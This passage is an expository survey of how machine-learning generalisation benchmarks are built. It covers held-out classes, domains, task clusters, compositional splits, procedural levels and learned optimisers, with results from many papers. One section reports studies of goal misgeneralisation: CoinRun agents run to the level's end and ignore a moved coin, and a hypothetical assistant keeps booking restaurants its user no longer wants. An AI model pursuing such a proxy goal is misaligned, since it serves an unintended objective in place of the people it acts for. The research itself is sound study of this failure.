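Prototypical Networks rank first on Zappos, tie for first on FEMNIST and rank third on mini-ImageNet. On Zappos with 50 training tasks, they lead the SVM by 3.6 points, but on mini-ImageNet they trail it by 1.5 points. Setlur and colleagues note that new methods often claim improvements of 1.5 points or less.

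Shoes and handwriting also differ from ImageNet photographs, so the change of images could explain the reversal. To check, Setlur and colleagues built an in-distribution test with the same kind of image, using new tasks made from about 700 unused photographs for each of mini-ImageNet's training classes. The four methods ranked in the same order as on Zappos, both on this test and on similarly modified versions of three other benchmarks.

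The out-of-distribution rankings were less consistent. When Setlur and colleagues tested on Zappos tasks built from shoe attributes absent from training, Prototypical Networks came first or tied for first, and the SVM came third. The SVM's win on mini-ImageNet therefore does not show that it generalises better to every kind of new class.

Some training choices also helped on one kind of test and hurt on the other. For instance, always using the same example images for each training class raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on new tasks drawn from the training classes. A developer who tunes only for new classes may be reducing accuracy on the training classes without measuring the loss.

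### Twenty classes are a small sample

Mini-ImageNet can supply nearly two million test tasks, but they all draw their classes from the same 20, so running more tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of those 20 classes.

Setlur and colleagues measured how often this uncertainty makes the worse method look better. They took pairs of trained methods whose true difference in accuracy on a larger set of classes was known, drew 100 random sets of test classes from that larger set, and compared the methods on each. They ran 20,000 tasks per comparison, so very little of the variation came from the choice of tasks within a set.

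| Benchmark | True difference (points) | Test classes | Classes in the larger set | Wrong winner | Lead overstated by more than 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 0.5 | 20 | 120 | 15% | 25% |
| mini-ImageNet | 0.5 | 20 | 552 | 20% | 24% |
| mini-ImageNet | 1.0 | 20 | 552 | 10% | 12% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 20 | 552 | 9% | 15% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 160 | 552 | 0% | 1% |

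For comparison, they ran a similar check on two ordinary image classifiers that also differed by 0.5 points, drawing random test images instead of random classes. The weaker classifier scored higher in 3% of draws.

Raising the number of test classes from 20 to 160 almost eliminated both kinds of error. More training classes also helped. When Setlur and colleagues cut the number of training classes in tiered-ImageNet from 351 to 64, the wrong method won about twice as often. They recommend larger benchmarks for this reason.

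### Choosing a version without seeing the test distribution

Training a method produces many versions of a model, one for each snapshot and choice of settings, and developers must choose which to submit before the final test. They usually choose using validation data from the same distribution as the test data. When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, they have no such data unless they take it from the test distribution itself.

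Few-shot benchmarks supply separate validation classes for choosing a training snapshot, but the distribution of these classes differs from those of both the training and test classes. Setlur and colleagues tracked a Prototypical Network as it trained on mini-ImageNet. Its accuracy on validation classes kept rising or held steady, while its accuracy on test classes started to fall after epoch 30. Among the snapshots after that point, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy was about −0.12, so validation accuracy did not help identify the best one. On another benchmark, FC-100, choosing by validation accuracy gave each of the four methods a result 0.7 to 1.2 points below that of its best snapshot. The methods' best results often differed by less than 1.5 points.

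They also tried choosing the snapshot by its accuracy on fresh tasks from the training classes. This worked well for Prototypical Networks on tiered-ImageNet. For the SVM on CIFAR-FS, it would have picked a poor snapshot, because after the learning rate dropped at epoch 20, accuracy kept improving on the training classes while getting worse on the test classes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied the same difficulty in domain generalisation, where a classifier trains on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and faces a new one, such as sketches. The labels stay the same and the inputs change. They built a testbed, DomainBed, and in its first release compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under three rules for choosing a version:

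- Hold back some images from every training domain and choose the version that does best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Hold out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the best average on the held-out domains. This assumes that all the domains are draws from one population, as in Baxter's environment.
- Choose the version that does best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle.

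Colored MNIST shows how much the rule can matter. In this dataset of handwritten digits, a digit's colour helps to predict its label, but the relation between the two changes from one domain to the next. The table compares ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training images, with Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the choice of test domain.

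| Rule for choosing a version | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images held back from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 2.1 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 11.7 |

IRM is either no better than ordinary training or almost 12 points ahead, depending on the rule used to choose its settings. The settings that give the large lead can't be found without data from the test domain. A classifier that relies on colour can score well on images held back from the training domains, then fail when the relationship between colour and label changes. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise reports that model snapshots with high validation accuracy often do badly on the test domain, and attributes this to such misleading correlations in the validation data.

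A method tuned on the test domain has not been tested on an unseen domain, because the test domain has become a validation task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reject this kind of tuning, called oracle selection, as a valid benchmarking method. When they use it for comparison, they allow only 20 queries per algorithm and consider only the final snapshot of each run, because a developer with unlimited access could train on the test domain. The worst practice is to compare methods selected under different rules. IRM under the oracle would appear to lead ordinary training under the first rule by 18 points.

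Across all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, which includes photographs, cartoons and sketches. They suspect that a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images, and careful tuning explain the improvement. They allow that some of the specialised algorithms might improve with the same treatment, but a published lead over a weakly tuned baseline is poor evidence of better generalisation. They recommend that every proposed algorithm include a method for choosing its settings.

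The usual version of Rotated MNIST uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a test digit has already appeared in training at another rotation. DomainBed removes this leakage by giving each angle its own digits.

### Holding out whole datasets

Splitting classes within one collection keeps the photographic style and type of object roughly constant between training and testing. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) goes further by combining ten image collections and holding out two completely (traffic signs, and everyday objects from MSCOCO). The other eight, which include birds, fungi, aircraft and handwritten characters, contribute separate classes to training, validation and testing.

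ImageNet's classes can be split by its hierarchy of concepts instead of at random. In one such split, all the classes under "device" go to testing and all those under "carnivore" to validation. This prevents one breed of dog from being in training and a similar breed in the test, which can happen in a random split.

The better method differs between the two held-out collections, so if the designers had held out only one, their choice of collection would have decided the winner. Of the seven methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared, their own Proto-MAML had the best average rank over all ten collections. It starts from the Prototypical Networks solution and then adjusts the network to the new task. A simpler method trains a classifier in the ordinary way and fits a new output layer to each task's examples. With training on ImageNet alone, the simpler method reached 66.8% on traffic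 signs and Proto-MAML 48.8%, but on MSCOCO the simpler method reached 34.9% and Proto-MAML 43.7%. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a later version of the benchmark with 13 collections, five of them unseen.

Triantafillou and colleagues also used Meta-Dataset to test whether more varied training helps, training each method on ImageNet alone and then on all eight training collections. The broader training helped mainly where it included data similar to the test. It raised accuracy substantially on new classes from the training collections that look unlike ImageNet. One method rose from 45.4% to 86.6% on handwritten characters, for example, but its training now included other handwritten characters. On the two collections that stayed unseen, the benefit mostly disappeared. Three of the seven methods improved on traffic signs, and only one improved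 on MSCOCO, by 0.3 points. All seven got worse on ImageNet's own test classes.

Tuning affected these rankings too. Triantafillou and colleagues chose all settings on ImageNet's validation classes, reasoning that ImageNet performance usually predicts performance elsewhere. Between the paper's acceptance and publication, they adopted a suggestion to let MAML take larger steps when adapting, and MAML's results improved significantly.

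### Breadth and shift as adjustable quantities

There is no measure of how much traffic signs differ from fungi, so Meta-Dataset cannot show how performance changes as the difference between tasks grows. *A Channel Coding Benchmark for Meta-Learning* (Li, Bohdal and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem in which this difference is measurable. A radio transmitter encodes a message as a string of symbols, noise distorts them on the way, and a neural network at the receiver has to recover the message. Each noise setting is a task. The transmitter first sends a few known messages, called pilot signals, which the receiver can use to adapt to the current noise.

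The designers control the noise, so they can set how widely the tasks vary and how far the test tasks lie from the training tasks. Let c be the transmitted string, y the received signal and ω the noise setting. Li and colleagues define two scores:

breadth = average over c of I(ω; y | c)

shift = average over c of [ KL(p_train ‖ p_test) + KL(p_test ‖ p_train) ]

I is mutual information, which measures how much the noise setting reveals about the received signal. If every task had the same noise, breadth would be zero. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so the score adds the divergences in both directions.

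For plain Gaussian noise with variance a in training and b in testing, the shift is ½(a/b + b/a) − 1 per symbol. Equal variances give zero, doubling the variance gives 0.25, and quadrupling it gives 1.125.

Li and colleagues used four families of simulated noise, including short bursts of interference and delayed echoes of the signal, and held out recordings from a real radio link. To vary breadth, they kept the test tasks fixed and trained on a narrow range of settings around them, then on a wider range, then on a mixture of all four families. Widening the range made no visible difference to the error rate, and mixing the families raised it slightly. The performance of Meta-World's multi-task methods fell far more when the number of tasks grew from ten to 50. All three of Li and colleagues' training distributions included the test distribution, so the experiment measured how adding irrelevant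 tasks to training affects performance on relevant ones. It could not show whether breadth helps with tasks outside the training range.

The shift experiments covered that case. Within the burst family, error rates rose gradually as the test noise moved away from the training range. Between families, the results depended on which families were used for training and testing. Training on echoes prepared a decoder fairly well for plain Gaussian noise, but training on bursts did not. No other single family prepared a decoder for bursts, which resembles the missing feature in the previous section's diversity condition.

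Decoders trained only on simulated noise also worked on the real radio link, where the best meta-learning methods made 96% fewer errors than an ordinary decoder. The ordinary decoder did not adapt to the pilot signals, though, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of meta-learning from the benefit of adapting at all. As the shift grew, the meta-learners' advantage over this non-adapting decoder tended to increase even though their own performance fell, so whether they appear more or less robust under shift depends on which measure is reported.

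The scores are hard to apply in other fields. Calculating the shift between two sets of photographs would require estimating a divergence between distributions with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. Li and colleagues suggest using a compressed representation of the images instead, but leave this to future work.

### Holding out clusters of language tasks

Language benchmarks have no noise setting to adjust, so their designers must judge which tasks are alike. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* when they tested instruction tuning, which trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions in the hope that it will follow instructions for new tasks. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, and used them to train FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters.

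Some earlier work counted a task as unseen if its dataset was absent from training. This is a weak condition for language, because different datasets can pose the same task. Several, for example, pose natural language inference, the problem of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so a model trained on four of them has already practised the task in the fifth. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out whole clusters. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the model tested on inference was trained on no inference datasets.

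Clusters can also overlap. Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases is close to judging whether each follows from the other, so Wei and colleagues dropped the paraphrase cluster when they tested inference, and dropped the inference cluster when they tested paraphrase. They acknowledge that assigning datasets to clusters is partly subjective. Text from the test sets may also have appeared in the model's pre-training data, a problem discussed in a later section.

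Wei and colleagues then varied the number of training clusters from one to seven, holding out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which added very little, and had not levelled off at seven. This supports the idea that breadth helps, but each new cluster also brought more datasets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more kinds of task from the effect of more tasks. They added the clusters in one fixed order, from the one with the most tasks to the one with the fewest, and note that the results don't show which cluster helped most.

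The benefit also depended on model size. On the same held-out clusters, instruction tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters and harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Testing only small models would have led to the conclusion that instruction tuning harms performance on unseen tasks.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also reports results for models trained on the same data without instructions, either with only inputs and outputs or with the dataset's name in front. Both versions did substantially worse on held-out clusters. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough, and the instruction format seems to have been part of the shared structure that transferred. Instruction tuning helped least where instructions added little. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of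 seven commonsense and coreference datasets, many of which ask the model to complete a sentence much as pre-training does.

FLAN's main result was that it beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets without seeing any examples in the prompt. For that comparison, Wei and colleagues used a separate set of labelled examples from each dataset to choose the best prompt phrasing, even though the model had not trained on the task. They also report the average over all phrasings, which better estimates performance for a user who has no labelled examples.

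### Familiar parts in new combinations

A cluster hold-out removes an entire kind of task from training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a narrower hold-out that kept every basic part in training but withheld combinations of parts. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions, such as "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", which the model must translate into database queries. All the questions pose the same task, so this split divides examples rather than tasks, but the method would also suit tasks that combine known skills.

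A computer generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. They look for splits in which atoms are about equally common in training and testing and compounds are as different as possible. If pₖ is the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in testing, then

atom divergence = 1 − Σ √(pₖ qₖ), summed over atoms

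compound divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9, summed over compounds

Both range from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap). The full method also weights the compounds so that a compound contained in a larger one doesn't count twice.

A toy dataset has two question forms, "Who …?" and "Did Nolan …?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". Half the training questions are "Who directed …?" and half are "Did Nolan produce …?". The test questions swap the verbs. Each of the four atoms (the two forms and the two verbs) makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 0. No compound appears in both sets, so every term in the compound sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

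If each of the two test compounds also makes up 5% of the training questions, and the original two make up 45% each, the atoms are still balanced. The compound divergence becomes 1 − 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.21. With exponents of 0.5, as in the atom formula, the divergence would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent because whether a compound appears in training at all matters more than how often it appears.

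Their most divergent splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of about 0.70 and an atom divergence of 0.02. They built similar splits for SCAN, an older dataset in which the model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three neural networks.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, divergent splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, divergent splits |
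|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

All three networks appear to have mastered the problem when tested on a random split. On the divergent splits, accuracy falls below 20%, even though the rules and the number of training questions (about 96,000 for CFQ) are the same. The most common error on one of these splits was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in a question about a female film producer.

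Between the two extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across CFQ splits, while differences in the length of questions and queries accounted for 11% to 22%. Earlier researchers often split by length or pattern, but these splits can be less demanding than they look. When Keysers and colleagues split CFQ so that no query pattern appeared in both training and testing, the compound divergence was only 0.008.

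They also say that developers should tune settings on a random split, which matches the lesson of DomainBed. If developers use validation questions with the same divergence as the test, the chosen settings reflect information about the test, and the result shows only that a network can be tuned for one known kind of shift. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, cites evidence that accuracy also falls with compound divergence for networks designed to handle new combinations.

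These accuracies come from three older networks that learned from CFQ or SCAN alone, whereas a current language model has already read a vast amount of text before it sees a CFQ question. For such a model, the compound divergence between CFQ's training and test questions no longer measures how new the test questions are, because it leaves out the combinations in the pre-training text. The model could score high on a divergent split by combining familiar parts or because it has seen the combinations before. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need to count compounds in the pre-training text as well, or invent rules that cannot have appeared there.

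## CoinRun and Procgen: how many training levels are needed and what held-out levels miss

Procedural generation uses a program to create tasks that people would otherwise design by hand. In a video game, the program takes a number called a seed and builds a level from it, choosing the layout and the obstacles. The same seed always produces the same level, and a new seed almost always produces a new one. Researchers can therefore train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on another, with as many levels in each set as they like.

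The same program generates the training and held-out levels, so the test is in-distribution. The program can also generate as many levels as researchers need, whereas Meta-World has only five tasks to hold out. This lets researchers measure how the score on new levels changes as the number of training levels grows.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured generalisation with a platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward. To build a level, the program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number and size of sections and how often obstacles appear.

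Some agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, of which each saw about two million. There are 2³² seeds, so a random test level has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being among those two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network with three convolutional layers and by a deeper one, averaged over five runs.

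| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's generalisation gap falls to 1.8 points, while the small network's is still 11.8. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the learner as well as the game.

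These scores are precise compared with those in the earlier sections. Each is an average over 10,000 attempts, so the sampling error from the choice of test levels is about one percentage point or less. Scores vary more between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points.

The number of levels needed also varies between games. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues tested in the same way, the gap was still 11.7 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered around each level, the gap nearly closed at 6,400 levels, with average scores of 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. But more levels can keep improving an agent after the gap has nearly closed. With an unlimited supply, both scores in CoinRun-Platforms rose to about 16.

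### Sixteen games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, to test whether these results held more widely. Its design rules make failures easier to interpret. The team gave each level generator as much freedom as the game's basic design allowed, so that agents could not succeed by memorising a few situations. The team also aimed to make every level solvable, and believes that more than 99% are. The games depend mainly on recognising objects and reacting to them, with little need for memory or elaborate exploration, so a low score on new levels is less likely to come from poor memory or exploration.

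Other rules keep the experiments practical. All the games use the same 15 actions and colour image size, so one training program works for all of them. A standard algorithm must make significant progress within 200 million time steps, and one processor core must simulate thousands of steps per second. Each game also has an easy setting that needs about an eighth of the computation.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and held-out performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Because repeating this experiment for every new method would take a lot of computation, they recommend training on 500 levels, near the point where generalisation begins. In some games, the gap was small at 500 levels only because the agent did badly on both training and held-out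 levels, as MAML did on Meta-World's ML45.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which resembles training on an ordinary Atari game. An agent moved to the next level when it succeeded and went back to the first when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

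These experiments test an agent on new levels of a game it has trained on, not on new games, and researchers can still tune an algorithm to the 16 public games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 competition therefore built four more games for the final evaluation. Holding out whole games tests the training algorithm itself, which is also the aim of the tests for learned update rules in the next section.

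### A threshold in the number of training tasks

A CoinRun score doesn't measure how an agent trained on few levels differs internally from one trained on many. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of difference in a setting simple enough to identify it. They examined in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

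Raventós and colleagues defined each task by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. They gave a small transformer up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, where y is the sum of the entries of x weighted by w, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer had to predict the output for each new input. They drew M training tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained the model on fresh examples of those tasks, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

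Two ideal predictors show what the model might have learned. The first assumes that the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−eᵢ/2σ²)

Here eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples so far. The second predictor, ridge regression, assumes that w could be any draw from the Gaussian:

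ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and a new task has w = 3. After the example x = 1, y = 3, the first predictor's estimate is 1, the closer training task, and further examples can't bring it closer to 3. Ridge regression gives 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4 after one example and 2.8 after four identical ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To locate the change more exactly, Raventós and colleagues fixed the number of tasks and gave the model more examples of each. With between about 1,000 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved the model closer and improved performance on new tasks.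 More data on the same tasks can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on how many tasks there are.

The behaviour above the threshold is surprising because the transformer was trained to minimise error on the training tasks, and the first predictor has the lowest possible error on them. The transformer solved new tasks by learning a predictor with higher training error.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ at 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of w. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, whereas in CoinRun the smaller network needed more levels, so a count from one problem is a poor guide to another. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language model's training text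 into tasks, which makes it hard to say what the equivalent count would be.

The paper describes the test tasks as fundamentally new, but the training and test tasks are random draws from the same Gaussian, so this is an in-distribution test, like CoinRun's.

### The coin that never moved

CoinRun's level generator varies the layout and the obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that looks for the coin and an agent that runs right while avoiding obstacles can therefore score equally well on every level the generator can produce. The deeper network's 98% on new levels doesn't show which of these strategies it learned.

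In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether a CoinRun agent learns to seek the coin or to run to the end of the level, where the coin normally sits. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than the deeper network needed to close its generalisation gap, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

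This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from a capability failure, such as running into an obstacle or getting stuck. It also differs from a failure caused by a badly chosen reward, because the training reward was correct and was given only for collecting the coin.

The raw score can make the failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect better avoidance of hazards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their agent's rewards barely changed, so it had probably been hitting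 the coin by accident.

Even describing the agent's goal as "run to the end" is ambiguous, because each training level ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand edge had always been in the same place, so telling these goals apart took two changes to the levels.

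Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other Procgen games. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training levels were consistent with either. In another maze, the agent used keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

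### How often the correlation must fail

Moving the coin in some training levels reduces the failure. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of levels with a randomly placed coin and found a large improvement at 2%, with further gains at higher shares. The training positions need not cover every position in the test. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, their agent learned to collect it anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

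*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why moving the coin in a few training levels may not prevent goal misgeneralisation. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the coin has moved in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most α in average score compared with the best possible agent, so it loses at most 0.01 if the coin has moved in 1% of levels. If training only gets within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with the agent that runs right. This shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions, but not how likely it is.

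The same arithmetic applies to the test. Suppose an agent solves 98% of ordinary levels but collects a moved coin only 55% of the time. If 1% of the test levels have a moved coin, its overall score is 97.6%, and the drop of 0.4 percentage points is no larger than the differences between training runs. A held-out set therefore needs enough levels in which the training correlation fails, and testers should score those levels separately. The designer has to think of the correlation before building them.

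### Randomising features that nobody named

A designer might avoid this requirement by randomising as many features as possible. If the program varies the position of every object, it will break the link between the coin and the right-hand edge even if nobody has noticed it. CoinRun-Platforms, for example, scatters its coins, so the agent has to explore and running right would not be enough. Procgen's original maze also puts the cheese in a random place, and Langosco and colleagues had to fix its position to produce the failure.

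But randomisation only changes the features that a programmer has made variable. Procgen's designers deliberately gave their level generators great freedom, yet CoinRun's coin still stayed at the end of the level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that building benchmarks purely by procedural generation does not help the field progress. They recommend, among other things, new benchmarks that vary the reward function.

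Shah and colleagues give an example of how a correlation can remain in training despite a good deal of randomisation. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed randomly in every episode. A partner that knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear at any moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route, but the partner was always right during training. When researchers replaced it with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its penalties. One proposed fix is to train with a wider range of partners, but someone must first recognise that the partner's reliability matters.

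Broad randomisation can also make the informative levels too rare. Suppose the intended goal and an unintended one differ only when three independent features each take one particular value out of five equally likely ones. Only 1 in 125 levels, or 0.8%, separates the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of such levels an agent needs to learn the intended goal when it trains on random draws from a fixed distribution. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in a version of the keys-and-chests game, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels separated the goals. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

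They also tested a way to find the informative levels without specifying the correlation. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a training program that favours high-regret levels will show it more of those levels. In theory, if the agent's expected regret is at most ε on every level, its average score is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of those levels, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

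The practical methods fell short of this guarantee but usually beat random sampling. When 1% of levels in the corner maze separated the goals, every regret-based method learned to find the cheese. The best method, which also made small edits to high-regret levels, succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share of such levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. However, it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests game.

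If no training level separated the goals, the search could succeed only by editing a level into one that did. For that, someone must have made the position of the cheese editable, and the reward must be correct in the new levels. Many features of real situations stay fixed throughout training without anyone having chosen to fix them. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants even though she now preferred video calls.

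## Learned optimisers and learning rules: testing on problems drawn after the method is frozen

A CoinRun agent learns its game through a training algorithm that people designed. Some researchers try to learn the training algorithm as well. Training a neural network means repeating one small step many times: compute the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and move the weights the other way. In the simplest algorithm, the step is

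new weights = old weights − α × g

where α, the learning rate, is a number that somebody has to choose. Adam, the most common algorithm in practice, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimiser replaces α × g with the output of another neural network, whose own weights researchers adjust until the networks it trains end up with a low error.

For a learned optimiser, one task is a whole training run, with its own dataset, network and measure of error. Test suites are therefore small, so the uncertainty from having few tasks is large.

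### VeLO and the limits of its training tasks

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO, a learned optimiser, at a far larger scale than anyone had trained one before, using about 4,000 months of time on Google's machine-learning chips. For each block of weights in the network being trained, a medium-sized network takes summary statistics, the current error and the fraction of training completed, and sets the weights of a tiny network. The tiny network then calculates the change to each weight in the block. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO to minimise the training error at the end of each run.

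A program generated the training problems because no ready-made collection existed. For each problem, it picked a type of network, a dataset, an error measure and details such as the number and width of the layers. It also altered some tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision. Because run times differed by a factor of more than 1,000, the program discarded slow tasks more often than fast ones. The resulting distribution covered many kinds of network but contained few large networks.

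The main test suite, VeLOdrome, has 83 tasks, each short enough to run on one chip in under an hour. On all 83, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half it was more than four times faster. On over 85% of them, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a relative of Adam. Metz and colleagues describe these tasks as similar to the training tasks but more conventional, so the suite is close to an in-distribution test.

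They also looked for failures on tasks unlike those in training, and found several.

| What changed | Range in training | Result outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | Few tasks above 25 million weights | Behind tuned Adam at 650 million weights; unstable on a language model with 8 billion |
| Length of the run | Up to 200,000 steps | On a materials-science task, worse at 200,000 steps than in shorter runs |
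| Starting point | Always random weights | Error jumped when VeLO took over from another optimiser |
| Kind of training | No reinforcement learning | A simulated four-legged robot walked less well than with Adam, or only stood still |

VeLO failed on some changes in model size and run length, even though these are parametric changes. It did better on some non-parametric changes, matching or beating tuned baselines on object detection and on networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, although its training had included neither. VeLO was trained on tasks that needed little compute, which made training feasible but left out the model sizes and run lengths at which a better optimiser would save the most money.

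One of the tests also became a validation task. Many VeLO runs diverged on a language model with 100 million weights. Metz and colleagues traced the problem to activations that grew without limit and added weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. With this change, VeLO beat its baseline at small batch sizes (the number of examples used in each step). This is evidence that the modified optimiser works on the problem that prompted the change, but another language model would have been a cleaner test.

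VeLO was promoted as an optimiser that needs no tuning. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a re-examination of its claims, points out that users must specify the number of training steps in advance. The main comparisons also use training error, which VeLO was trained to reduce, whereas most users care about error on new data.

### AlgoPerf's workloads and their variants

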